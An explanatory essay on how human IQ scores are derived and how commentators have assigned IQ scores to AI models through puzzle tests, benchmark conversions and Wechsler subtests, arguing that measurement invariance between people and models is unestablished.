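# Measuring AI on an IQ scale, and what sudden jumps in test scores would mean

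## What an IQ score says about a person

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a number that shows how a person's result on a set of mental tasks compares with the results of other people of the same age. Psychologists developed it for schoolchildren early in the twentieth century, and schools, clinics, armies and employers have used it since. More recently, people have begun to describe artificial intelligence in the same terms, for example by giving a program an IQ of 136 or placing it between a fool and Einstein. Some also argue that a small improvement in a program's design could move it a long way up such a scale. Whether either idea makes sense depends on what an IQ score means for people.

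### From right answers to a score

An IQ test consists of small problems called items. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a family of tests that John C. Raven introduced in 1936, each item is a pattern with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from several options. The version for children has 36 items with six options each. Each right answer earns one point, so raw scores range from 0 to 36.

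A raw score of 26 means very little by itself, since nobody can tell from it whether the items were easy. The makers of a test therefore give the same items to a large group of people, the norm sample, and record how many of them reach each raw score at each age. They turn the raw score into a rank within that group, and the rank into a position on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. (The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average. On a bell curve about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean, which here means between 85 and 115.) The last step is a formula:

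IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the person lies above or below the average for their age.

For example, *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India* (Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli, 2026) gives a table for converting the number of right answers to a percentile, based on the results of 1,752 children aged 8 to 11. A nine-year-old with 26 right answers is at the 91st percentile, ahead of roughly 91% of children that age. On a bell curve the 91st percentile lies 1.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the child's IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.34, or 120. An eleven-year-old with the same 26 right answers gets 115, because older children do better on average.

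If the raw scores already follow a bell curve, one can skip the percentile and compute z = (x − M)/S, where x is the raw score and M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the norm sample. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *A test-retest dataset for assessing long-term reliability of brain morphology*, did this for 61 students in Beijing who had half an hour to complete 36 harder matrices. Their norms came from undergraduates, with a mean of 22.17 and a standard deviation of 5.60. The Beijing students averaged 26.9, which gives an IQ of about 113, where 100 is the average for undergraduates rather than for the general population. A perfect score gives 137, the highest IQ possible on that test with those norms.

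The same answers can earn very different IQ scores depending on the norm sample. The older Indian norms were based on 338 children, all from private schools and nearly all with parents who held a diploma or degree. Vogelzang and colleagues found that 78.5% of the government-school children in their sample had an IQ of 80 or lower on those norms. An eleven-year-old with 16 right answers scored below 60, well within the range that leads clinicians to suspect an intellectual disability. The same 16 answers earn a 95 when compared with those of other government-school children. The new norms don't give a "true" IQ either, and their makers warn that private-school children would score too high on them.

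For this reason, publishers of the major tests choose their samples carefully and periodically collect new ones. Pearson collected the norms for the current Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale in 2023 and 2024 from a sample that matches the census on five demographic variables. Tests need new norms because raw scores drift. Through much of the twentieth century, they rose by about three IQ points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. A person who takes a test with thirty-year-old norms may therefore score about nine points higher than they would with current norms.

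Even with good norms a single score is a rough estimate. In one comparison of three respected tests, a pupil scored 90 on one, 95 on another and 111 on the last. When Vogelzang and colleagues retested 629 of their children after about a year, the two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.52. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1: at 1 two measures rise together in perfect step, and at 0 neither is any guide to the other.)

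The word "quotient" is left over from an older method. The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who published their test in 1905, expressed a child's result as a mental age, the age at which a typical child solves the same problems. In 1912, William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and Lewis Terman's American version of the test multiplied the result by 100. A six-year-old who performed like a typical nine-year-old thus had an IQ of 9/6 × 100 = 150. This method fails for adults because mental age eventually stops rising, so the average person's quotient would then fall with every birthday. David Wechsler's adult test of 1939 made the rank-based score popular, and all the main tests now use it.

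### How rare the high scores are

Since a modern IQ is a rank in disguise, each score corresponds to a fixed rarity.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | a little over 1 in 31,000 |

The equal steps in the left-hand column correspond to very unequal steps in the right-hand column. People with an IQ of 130 are about seven times as rare as people with an IQ of 115, while people with an IQ of 160 are more than forty times as rare as people with an IQ of 145.

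These figures are calculated from the bell curve, not counted. In a norm sample of 1,752 children, one would expect two or three to score 145 or above and nobody to reach 160, so a publisher who prints a score of 160 is extrapolating. Most tests stop at 160, and a score higher than any living person's would not correspond to any rank among people. On the older quotient, a given score did not even have a fixed rarity. In the group that Terman used for his 1937 revision, about 3 people in 10,000 scored in the 160s, about ten times as many as the bell curve predicts for 160 and above.

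### Why one number works at all

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, including subjects as far apart as mathematics and music. This tendency is the justification for using a single number to summarise performance on such different tasks as vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles with shapes. From this, Spearman inferred a general factor, which psychologists write as *g*. Statistically, *g* is the weighted average of test results that best accounts for the tendency.

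The observation has held up very well. Clearer Thinking, a non-profit project that also sells a cognitive test, gave 3,691 people a selection from 62 tasks, which ranged from riddles and logic to reaction time and the mental rotation of objects and included several that its staff had invented. Nearly every task correlated positively with nearly every other. One weighted average accounted for about 45% of the variation in results, within the usual range of 40 to 60% given in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. That is a lot for one number, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and two people with the same IQ can have different strengths. The tasks also left out some abilities that one might call intelligent, such as dancing, making art and finding one's way in the wild.

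The general factor, *g*, describes differences between people, so nobody can compute it from one person's results alone. Scores from a group of AI models may also yield a general factor, but it would describe differences between those models.

Researchers disagree about what causes the correlations. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) sets out the main explanations. In Spearman's view, people have more or less of a single underlying thing that raises performance on all kinds of tests. Similarly, the readings of a set of mediocre thermometers rise and fall together because there is a real temperature that they all measure. After a century, psychologists still do not agree on what the underlying thing is. Some have proposed brain size, and others working memory or processing speed.

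Godfrey Thomson and Edward Thorndike thought that test results could correlate without a single general ability behind them. In their view, any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and this overlap is enough to make the results correlate. Critics reply that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards must share many processes, yet results on the two are often only modestly correlated, while some tests with little in common correlate strongly. They add that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific skill, when the shared-process theory would predict a general decline. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how solid these findings are.

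Their own proposal, mutualism, is that abilities help each other grow. A child with more words can follow more reasoning, and a child who reasons well picks up words faster. They write the growth of an ability as

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ its rate of growth, and Kᵢ a limit that depends on genes and environment. The first term is the growth that the ability would manage alone, which slows as it nears the limit. The second is the help it gets from the others, with Mᵢⱼ as the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. In their simulations the limits for different abilities were unrelated, so no common source of talent existed, and the abilities still ended up positively correlated.

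If every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model predicts the same correlations as a model with one common cause. Researchers therefore can't tell the two apart from tests given on a single occasion, and have to follow people as they develop. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, and the other theories compared in the study do not. This is decent evidence that abilities feed each other at that age, but the study covers only two abilities and doesn't rule out a common cause operating as well. Van der Maas and colleagues themselves accept that all three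 mechanisms may play a part.

The dispute affects how literally we can take the phrase "more intelligence". If *g* is like temperature, a high IQ reflects a large amount of a single quantity. If *g* is more like an economic index, it summarizes many separate things, and there may be no single quantity that a person, or anything else, could have more of.

### What IQ predicts

IQ is best at predicting success in school. *The Role of Need for Cognition and Its Interaction with Fluid Intelligence* cites a pooled analysis of many studies that found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and grades. Intelligence therefore accounts for about 29% of the variation in grades (the square of the correlation). *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* objects that even this link is partly circular, because test designers from Binet onwards chose items with schoolwork in mind.

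The estimates for work are further apart. A widely cited analysis by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which *Stronger Together* relies on, found a correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and job performance. Clearer Thinking found a correlation of 0.18 for job performance and 0.15 for household income. People in its study rated their own work, which may explain part of the difference. It also found that personality predicted almost every outcome better than IQ did, with grades as the exception. *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* found a correlation of 0.62 between measures of childhood ability and years of education, and years of education were more closely tied to income and occupational status than childhood ability was.

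In Clearer Thinking's data, the correlation between IQ and job performance was 0.48 among people with an IQ of 92 or below, and close to zero among people above that. The low-scoring group had only 175 members, so the result may not hold up. If it does, a ten-point difference in IQ would matter a good deal for job performance among low scorers and hardly at all among everyone else.

### Why 150 is not half as much again as 100

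In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by what one may do with their numbers. On an ordinal scale, only the order counts. Geologists rank minerals by which scratches which, but the ranks don't show how much harder one mineral is than the next. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is being measured. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the Celsius scale sets its zero at the freezing point of water. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too. On the Kelvin scale, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293, so the warmer temperature is about 3.5% higher.

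IQ has no true zero, so the ratio between two scores doesn't measure how much smarter one person is than another. The mean of 100 is a convention. If the test makers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, someone with an IQ of 150 would score 833 and appear to be 67% smarter than the average person instead of 50%, with the same answers. A score of 150 means that about 1 person in 2,300 scores as high. The "50% smarter" reading perhaps survives from the time when IQ was a quotient, mental age divided by actual age. A child with a score of 150 then had a mental age 50% higher than their actual age, but that was a ratio of ages, not of intelligence.

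It is harder to say whether IQ is at least an interval scale. A version of Stevens's table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw test scores under ordinal scales. It lists standard scores, which include IQ scores, under interval scales, but with a question mark. The doubt is reasonable, because the spacing of IQ points comes from the bell curve that the test makers impose. In the new Indian norms for nine-year-olds, going from 5 right answers to 7 raises the score from 60 to 70, while two more right answers in the middle of the range add about five points. It isn't obvious that either spacing matches differences in ability.

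### Benchmarks

Researchers usually measure AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored most often as a percentage correct. A benchmark result is like a raw score on an IQ test, where the nine-year-old with 26 right answers out of 36 would have 72%. The percentage is a ratio scale for the number of tasks solved, so a system at 80% has solved twice as many as one at 40%. It guarantees only a ranking by ability, however, because it depends on how many easy and hard tasks the makers included. An ordinary benchmark also has no norm sample, so anyone who wants to turn a score into an IQ has to compare it with the scores of a group of people.

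## How AI systems have been given IQ scores

The most direct way to give an AI model an IQ is to have it take a human IQ test and score it against human norms. A Finnish psychologist tried this in March 2023 with the verbal part of a Wechsler test, according to 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, got a verbal IQ of 155 but could not name the father of Sebastian's children. The psychologist had to leave out the non-verbal part because ChatGPT had no eyes, ears or hands.

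### Setting a puzzle test

The longest series of scores comes from TrackingAI, a site run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. Every week it gives more than thirty models the online test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 pattern puzzles similar to Raven's matrices, and people have 25 minutes to solve them.

Lott's first attempts, in early 2024, failed because the models could not make out the pictures. He explains in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. So he described all 35 puzzles in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could in theory draw them. With these, ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, which gave it an IQ of 85.

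TrackingAI now tests some models with the descriptions and others with the original pictures. The choice used to make a large difference to scores. In June 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 133 with the descriptions and 86 with the pictures of the same puzzles. Part of the difference may be that whoever writes a description has to decide which features of the picture to mention, which is already a step towards solving the puzzle.

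The next step is to turn right answers into an IQ. Mensa Norway gives people no score below 85 and none above 145. Lott noticed that near the bottom of this range each right answer is worth 3 points, so he continued at the same rate below 85, and TrackingAI also continues past 145 at the top. The published scores fit a simple formula:

IQ = 46 + 3n

where n is the number of right answers. Thirteen right answers give 85, twenty-five give 121, and all thirty-five give 151. A model that picks its answers at random gets 63.5 on average, so a score of 64 shows no ability at these puzzles whatsoever.

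These numbers are extrapolations outside the range from 85 to 145. The formula gives a model 145 for 33 right answers and 151 for all 35, while a person who gets all 35 right scores 145.

A model can give different answers to the same puzzle on different days, so TrackingAI publishes the average of the model's last seven tests. This average can be a score that no single test could produce. For example, five tests with 34 right answers and two with 33 average 147. The averages still vary a fair amount. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), a chart of TrackingAI's results from 5 June of that year, puts Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet at 127. By 13 June its score had fallen to 118, a difference of three puzzles.

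### The scores since 2024

| Date | Model | IQ on the Mensa Norway test |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ChatGPT-4 | 85 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | just over 100 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 | 121 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 136 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 151 |

The rise between March and September 2024 came with o1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that Lott expected at the time that models would pass 140 in 2026. They passed it slightly earlier. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147 soon after its release.

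By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had solved all 35 puzzles seven times in a row, and GPT-6 Astra had done it from the pictures. A perfect score corresponds to an IQ of 151, which about 1 person in 3,000 reaches or exceeds on the bell curve. Later models can only equal that score, however capable they are. Differences just below the top depend on very few puzzles. Nearly every model solves the first ten, while five had solved the last one and only two had solved number 33.

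NetEase (网易) describes a rise from 64 to 151 in two and a half years. That compares one of the weakest models of March 2024, which did no better than random guessing, with the best models of September 2026. Comparing the best models at both dates gives a rise of about 50 points, or roughly 20 points a year, which is still very fast.

### Public and offline puzzles

The Mensa Norway puzzles are online, and AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of material from the internet, so a model may have been trained on the puzzles or on discussions of their answers. To check for this, Lott made a second set of puzzles in 2024 and kept it offline. The o1 model still scored higher than the other models on the new set. Across both tests, estimates of its IQ ranged from 100 to 120.

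Scores on the two tests can differ widely. When o3 came out in April 2025, it scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one, as CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports. About 1 person in 120 has an IQ of 136 or more, while about 1 in 7 has 116 or more.

In July 2026 several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test, including one that worked from pictures. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that no language model had passed 130 on it before. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came next with 130. One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 145 on the public test that September, so the gap between its two scores was about nine points, less than half of o3's. I would not read much into the narrower gap, because a model that scores 145 on the public test can gain at most six more points there.

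It isn't clear what causes the gap. Models may remember some of the public puzzles, but the offline puzzles may also be harder than public puzzles worth the same number of IQ points. Two scores aren't enough to separate these explanations. The best offline score rose from 116 to 136 in fifteen months. Memory of published puzzles can't explain that rise if the offline set has stayed out of the training data, though testing a commercial model normally requires sending the questions to the company that runs it. The offline scores are therefore the better evidence that models have improved at this kind of puzzle, and they suggest a rise of about 16 points a year.

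### Converting benchmark results

Ryan Shea, an American engineer and investor, took a different approach with AI IQ, a site that drew wide attention in May 2026. Shea gives the models no test of his own. He takes their results on twelve existing benchmarks, which he sorts into four groups:

| Group | Benchmarks | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | working out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares |
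| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench | problems from school competitions up to research level |
| Programmatic | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode | fixing faults in software, writing scientific programs |
| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond | expert questions, many of them in the sciences |

Each benchmark has a curve that assigns an IQ to every possible result. Shea then combines the IQs within each group and takes a plain average of the four groups:

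IQ = ¼ (abstract + mathematical + programmatic + academic)

A model needs results in at least two groups to receive an IQ, and missing results lower its score. Shea also sets a lower maximum for benchmarks that he considers easy or whose questions are probably in training data, so a model can't reach a very high IQ by doing well on those alone.

*AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* notes that Shea himself designed the curves that AI IQ uses in place of a norm sample. The site describes them as "hand-calibrated". It shows the shape of each curve, but VentureBeat found that it does not publish the underlying data or the exact formulas, so outsiders can't easily check why a given result should convert to an IQ of 120 rather than 105.

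The site's chart of scores over time starts in late 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at about 75. By early 2026 the best models were at about 135, a rise of 60 points in 30 months, or 24 points a year. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 136, followed by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 132 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 131. A group of Chinese models scored between 112 and 118.

The rise is similar to the one on the Mensa Norway test. I think the similarity only weakly supports either figure, because the points on AI IQ depend on hand-drawn curves.

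### How the curve changes the IQ

A small example shows how much depends on the drawing. Suppose two people each draw a curve for ARC-AGI-2. They agree that a result of 0% should mean an IQ of 70 and a result of 100% an IQ of 145, but they disagree about the middle. One thinks an average adult would solve half the puzzles, so the first curve goes through 100 at the halfway point. The other thinks only a gifted adult would manage that, so the second curve goes through 125. Both join their points with straight lines. (I made up these curves for the example, and they are not Shea's.)

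The second column shows real results for three models from autumn 2026, taken from the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark.

| Model | Result on ARC-AGI-2 | IQ on the first curve | IQ on the second curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam 1.0 | 23.5% | 84 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 110 | 130 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 139 | 143 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 11.3 percentage points above the halfway mark. On the first curve, each of those points is worth 0.9 IQ points, so the model's IQ is 100 + 0.9 × 11.3, or 110. The second curve gives 125 + 0.4 × 11.3, or 130. The same answers therefore put the model somewhat above average on the first curve and at the usual entry level for Mensa on the second.

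The gaps between the models also change. On the first curve, Haiku is about as far above Beam as Fable is above Haiku. On the second, Haiku's lead over Beam is more than two and a half times Fable's lead over Haiku. The models' answers give no reason to prefer one curve over the other. Choosing between them would require giving the same puzzles to a large sample of people with known IQs.

One curve has a much smaller effect on AI IQ's overall score. If the two abstract benchmarks count equally, a change of 19 points on one of them moves the abstract group by about 10 points and the overall IQ by about 2.4. That could still matter at the top, where one point separates Opus 4.7 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing a curve can reverse the overall order of two models, because a steeper curve makes its benchmark count for more in the average. Their order on that benchmark stays the same as long as the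 curve always rises. If all twelve curves were too generous, the errors would not cancel out. The gain of 60 points in 30 months depends on the curves in the same way.

### The Wechsler scale

Psychologists usually base an adult's IQ on more than puzzles. The Wechsler scale also includes questions about words and general knowledge, memory tasks and tests of speed, and gives a separate score for each area on the same scale as an IQ. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave much of the scale's fourth edition to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

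The researchers typed the questions in as text, or supplied pictures where a task needed them, and followed the manual's instructions closely. When these included the word "Listen", some models replied that they were listening and others that they could not hear. Two clinical psychologists marked the answers. Since a model has no meaningful age, the researchers used the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

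The researchers had to leave out some of the Wechsler tasks. They replaced one, which requires the test-taker to arrange real blocks, with another task that the manual allows. They left out the speed tests because they saw no fair way to give them to the models. The Wechsler rules don't permit an overall IQ without the speed tests, so the models received scores for only three areas.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
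|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

The working-memory scores are the easiest to explain, because a person hears a string of up to nine digits once and has to remember it, while a model still has the digits in its input when it answers. The researchers acknowledge that this gave the models an advantage. The perceptual tasks used pictures, which models in 2024 interpreted poorly. Only about 2 in 1,000 people in the test's norm sample had a gap between verbal and perceptual scores as wide as these models had.

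GPT-4 Turbo is also listed on AI IQ, with a score of about 75. Its "IQ" is 50, 75, 136 or 150, depending on the procedure and the part of the test. A person's scores also vary from test to test, but by far less than 100 points.

The Wechsler results are now mainly of historical interest because models reached both ends of the human scale. Several had the highest possible score for working memory, and some had a perceptual score at the bottom. To address this, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) built a new test for models, the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark, described in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. It has 428 items in nine parts. The memory items use sequences of up to 1,600 digits or letters, more than any person could hold in mind.

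The new test compares models with a reference model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, instead of with human norms, so it lacks the comparison with people that makes an IQ score attractive. After allowing for the difficulty of each item, the researchers found that the odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 52 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Performance on the picture tasks also improved a great deal, with Gemini 1.5 Flash solving 29% of the pattern puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solving 80%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro got a perfect score on all four memory parts, so those parts can't measure further improvement, and the researchers expect to need harder items and new reference models.

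### What people like about the scale

Most readers know that an IQ of 130 is high, but not whether 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 is good. The technology commentator Thibaut Mélen welcomed AI IQ because it made progress "much easier to understand" than "another giant leaderboard table". VentureBeat similarly argues that it helps companies that buy access to models. AI firms publish results on different benchmarks and often choose the flattering ones, so a buyer would otherwise have to compare dozens of tables. AI IQ's chart of scores against costs shows buyers that some models with scores between 112 and 120 cost about $1 to $5 for a task on which GPT-5.5 costs more than $30.

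I find this defence reasonable, within limits. If the benchmarks and curves stay fixed, a single number can show which models are ahead and whether the best ones are improving, much as a share index summarises a stock market. Critics reply that models' abilities are too uneven for one number, an objection that applies to any overall score, whether or not it is called an IQ.

An IQ score compares a model with people, and readers are most likely to misinterpret that comparison. When o1 solved 25 of the 35 Mensa Norway puzzles, for an IQ score of 121, The Deep Dive ran a headline calling it smarter than 9 out of 10 people. The arithmetic is right, since about 92% of people have an IQ below 121. But the result only shows that o1, given the pictures in words, solved more of these puzzles than about nine in ten people would. Whether it is also smarter than them depends on whether the puzzles measure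 the same ability in a model as in a person.

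## Whether an IQ test measures the same thing in a machine

A person who solves 25 of the 35 Mensa Norway puzzles probably also has a good vocabulary and did well at school, although the puzzles involve neither words nor schoolwork. Psychologists can infer this because they have tested many people and know which abilities usually go together. They found those links in people, so the same inference does not automatically apply to OpenAI's o1, which also solved 25 of the puzzles.

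### Validity and invariance

Psychologists call intelligence a construct, meaning a trait that nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a strict definition, under which the trait has to exist and differences in it have to cause differences in the score. They compare giving human tests to machines with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

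A test can also be valid for most people but not all. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could not speak and answered slowly through a machine. A conventional IQ test would have put him at a severe disadvantage, and a low score would have reflected his difficulty in answering.

Before comparing two groups, psychologists therefore check for measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both. The usual check starts from a simple model of the score on a single item:

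Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on item i, ξ is the test-taker's ability and εᵢ is random error. The intercept, αᵢ, is the expected score of someone with an ability of zero, which usually stands for the average. The loading, λᵢ, is the amount by which the expected score rises when ability rises by one unit. For people and models to be comparable, every item needs the same loading and the same intercept in both groups:

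λᵢ(people) = λᵢ(models) and αᵢ(people) = αᵢ(models)

If an item has the same intercept and loading for people and models, a person and a model with equal ability have the same expected score on it. If the intercepts differ, the item is easier for one group at the same level of ability. If the loadings differ, the item is more sensitive to ability in one group.

Human norms can overstate a model's ability and understate its improvement. Suppose, for example, that people's scores on a 36-item test follow the formula 20 + 5ξ, where ξ is ability in standard deviations, while models' scores follow 28 + 2ξ. A person with 30 right answers has an ability of 2, which is an IQ of 130. A model with 30 right answers has an ability of only 1, or 115 on the IQ scale, but its score also converts to 130 under the human norms. If the model's ability then rises by one standard deviation, it gets two more right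 answers, and its IQ under the human norms rises by only 6 points instead of 15.

### Remembering digits

The clearest real example is digit span, the Wechsler task of repeating a string of digits. People can repeat about seven digits on average, and about five backwards. Fewer than one in five people in their late twenties can repeat nine, the longest string in the task.

All ten models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested repeated nine digits. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), the models tested also repeated strings of up to 50 digits almost perfectly. A model can copy the digits from its input, so the intercept in the equation is already at the maximum score and the loading is close to zero. A weak model and a strong one therefore get the same result.

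Google's Gemini Nano, a small model designed to run on a device, shows how misleading the score can be. It repeated nine digits forwards but only three backwards, and could not do a related task with letters and numbers at all. Only about 1% of people have such a large gap between forward and backward recall. An examiner who knew only that a person could repeat nine digits forwards would expect them to do well on the other two tasks.

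Repeating digits backwards distinguishes between models, but mostly at lengths beyond ordinary human ability. Most of the models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* managed between 11 and 20 digits. The task may therefore measure something useful about models, but probably not the memory limit it measures in people.

A person who could read the digits from a sheet of paper would get full marks too, so this is arguably only a fault in the way researchers give the test. The fault is unusually easy to diagnose in digit span. Nobody knows as clearly how a model solves pattern puzzles, so a similar difference would be harder to notice there.

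### Checks on language models

Researchers can test for invariance directly by collecting item-by-item answers from people and models, estimating the loadings and intercepts in each group, and comparing them. Most studies of this kind have used personality questionnaires, so the evidence about IQ items is largely indirect.

Sühr and colleagues demonstrate the method on the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", from a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. In a sample of 470 people, the statement had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness. When the researchers gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variation among people and about 6% in GPT-4.

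The comparison has an obvious weakness, because the human figure describes differences between 470 people, while the model figure describes random variation in one model's answers. If one person answered the same questionnaire a hundred times, their answers would probably not show the usual five traits either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. They add that invariance also failed in earlier experiments that created variation by telling a model to answer as different characters.

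Their paper also describes how a model could get a normal personality score just by agreeing with every statement. Questionnaires include reversed statements, for which agreeing gives a low score instead of a high one. A model that answers "agree a little" to everything gets 4 points on each ordinary statement and 2 on each reversed one. If there are equally many of each, its average is 3, well within the range of human averages. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study of three models that did tend to agree with both statements and their opposites.

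At least one check has succeeded. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire with those of models imitating them. The answers of Gemma-4-31B-it, a Google model, fell into the same groups as human answers under several sets of instructions, while Qwen 3.5 Plus often matched only after the researchers removed some items. Having the same groups is a weaker condition than having the same loadings and intercepts, but the difference between the two models suggests that invariance has to be tested for each model.

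Researchers can also check whether a test score predicts what a model does elsewhere. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to black and white users, and advise people facing moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores were at best weakly related to this behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with better scores tended to behave worse.

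The questionnaires had passed an easier test, in that models with higher scores for sexism also tended to have higher scores for racism, with a correlation of 0.47, much as psychologists find in people. Scores can therefore correlate as expected and still predict behaviour poorly.

This finding only partly applies to IQ scores. A model can choose the polite answer to a question about women without writing fairer letters, but it can't solve a puzzle by choosing the answer that sounds best. To check IQ scores in a similar way, researchers would test whether models that solve more puzzles also do better at other work that requires reasoning.

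Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, gave models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 questions on reasoning, general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. Each answer got two marks, one for exactly matching the expected answer and one from a second model that judged whether the answer contained the right idea. The models' IQ scores ranged from 85 to 121, yet they often did badly on exact matching. In mathematics, for instance, GPT-5 got 97% from the judge and 28% by exact match. Over 1,800 answers, the correlation between the two marks was only 0.175.

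Reddy concludes that human tests are fundamentally incompatible with language models, but the study is too flawed to support this. Much of the gap comes from a marking rule that gives no credit for "The capital of France is Paris" when the expected answer is "Paris", though a human examiner would accept the full sentence. The abstract reports exact-match scores on general knowledge as near zero in one sentence and 100% in another. The tables show 100% for every model, alongside judge's marks of 25% to 62%. These discrepancies look more like a marking error than a fact about machines.

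Reddy's IQ figures are also unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 121 by one formula and 81 by another. The judge scored GPT-5 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four areas, but the first formula gives GPT-5 an IQ 21 points lower. Reddy does not give the human averages used in the conversion, so readers cannot check the IQs. The study is most useful as a warning about marking rules.

### A small program with an average IQ

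Doubts about IQ tests for machines long predate language models. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that Sanghi wrote as an undergraduate project. The program averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100.

The program looked for keywords to identify the type of question and then tried a fixed list of rules. Given 7, 10, 13, 16, it would find that the numbers rose by equal steps and answer 19. It could also handle mixtures of rules. In the series 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, each number from the third onwards is the sum of the previous two plus 2, so the next is 32. For questions that asked for letters to complete two words, it searched a list of 25,143 words.

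The program's developers helped it a good deal by rewriting most of the questions in a form it could process. For types of question it could not handle, such as those with pictures, they gave it the average score from guessing. Its scores also varied far more than a person's normally would, from 59 on one test to 112.5 on another, depending mainly on how many number series the test contained.

Even so, the result is a reason not to take a machine's IQ at face value. In people, skill at completing series is closely tied to the general factor, *g*, so someone who is good at it is usually good at many other mental tasks. The program was good at it but could do almost nothing else. The link between series and other abilities comes from how people differ from one another, and it did not hold for a machine built to complete series.

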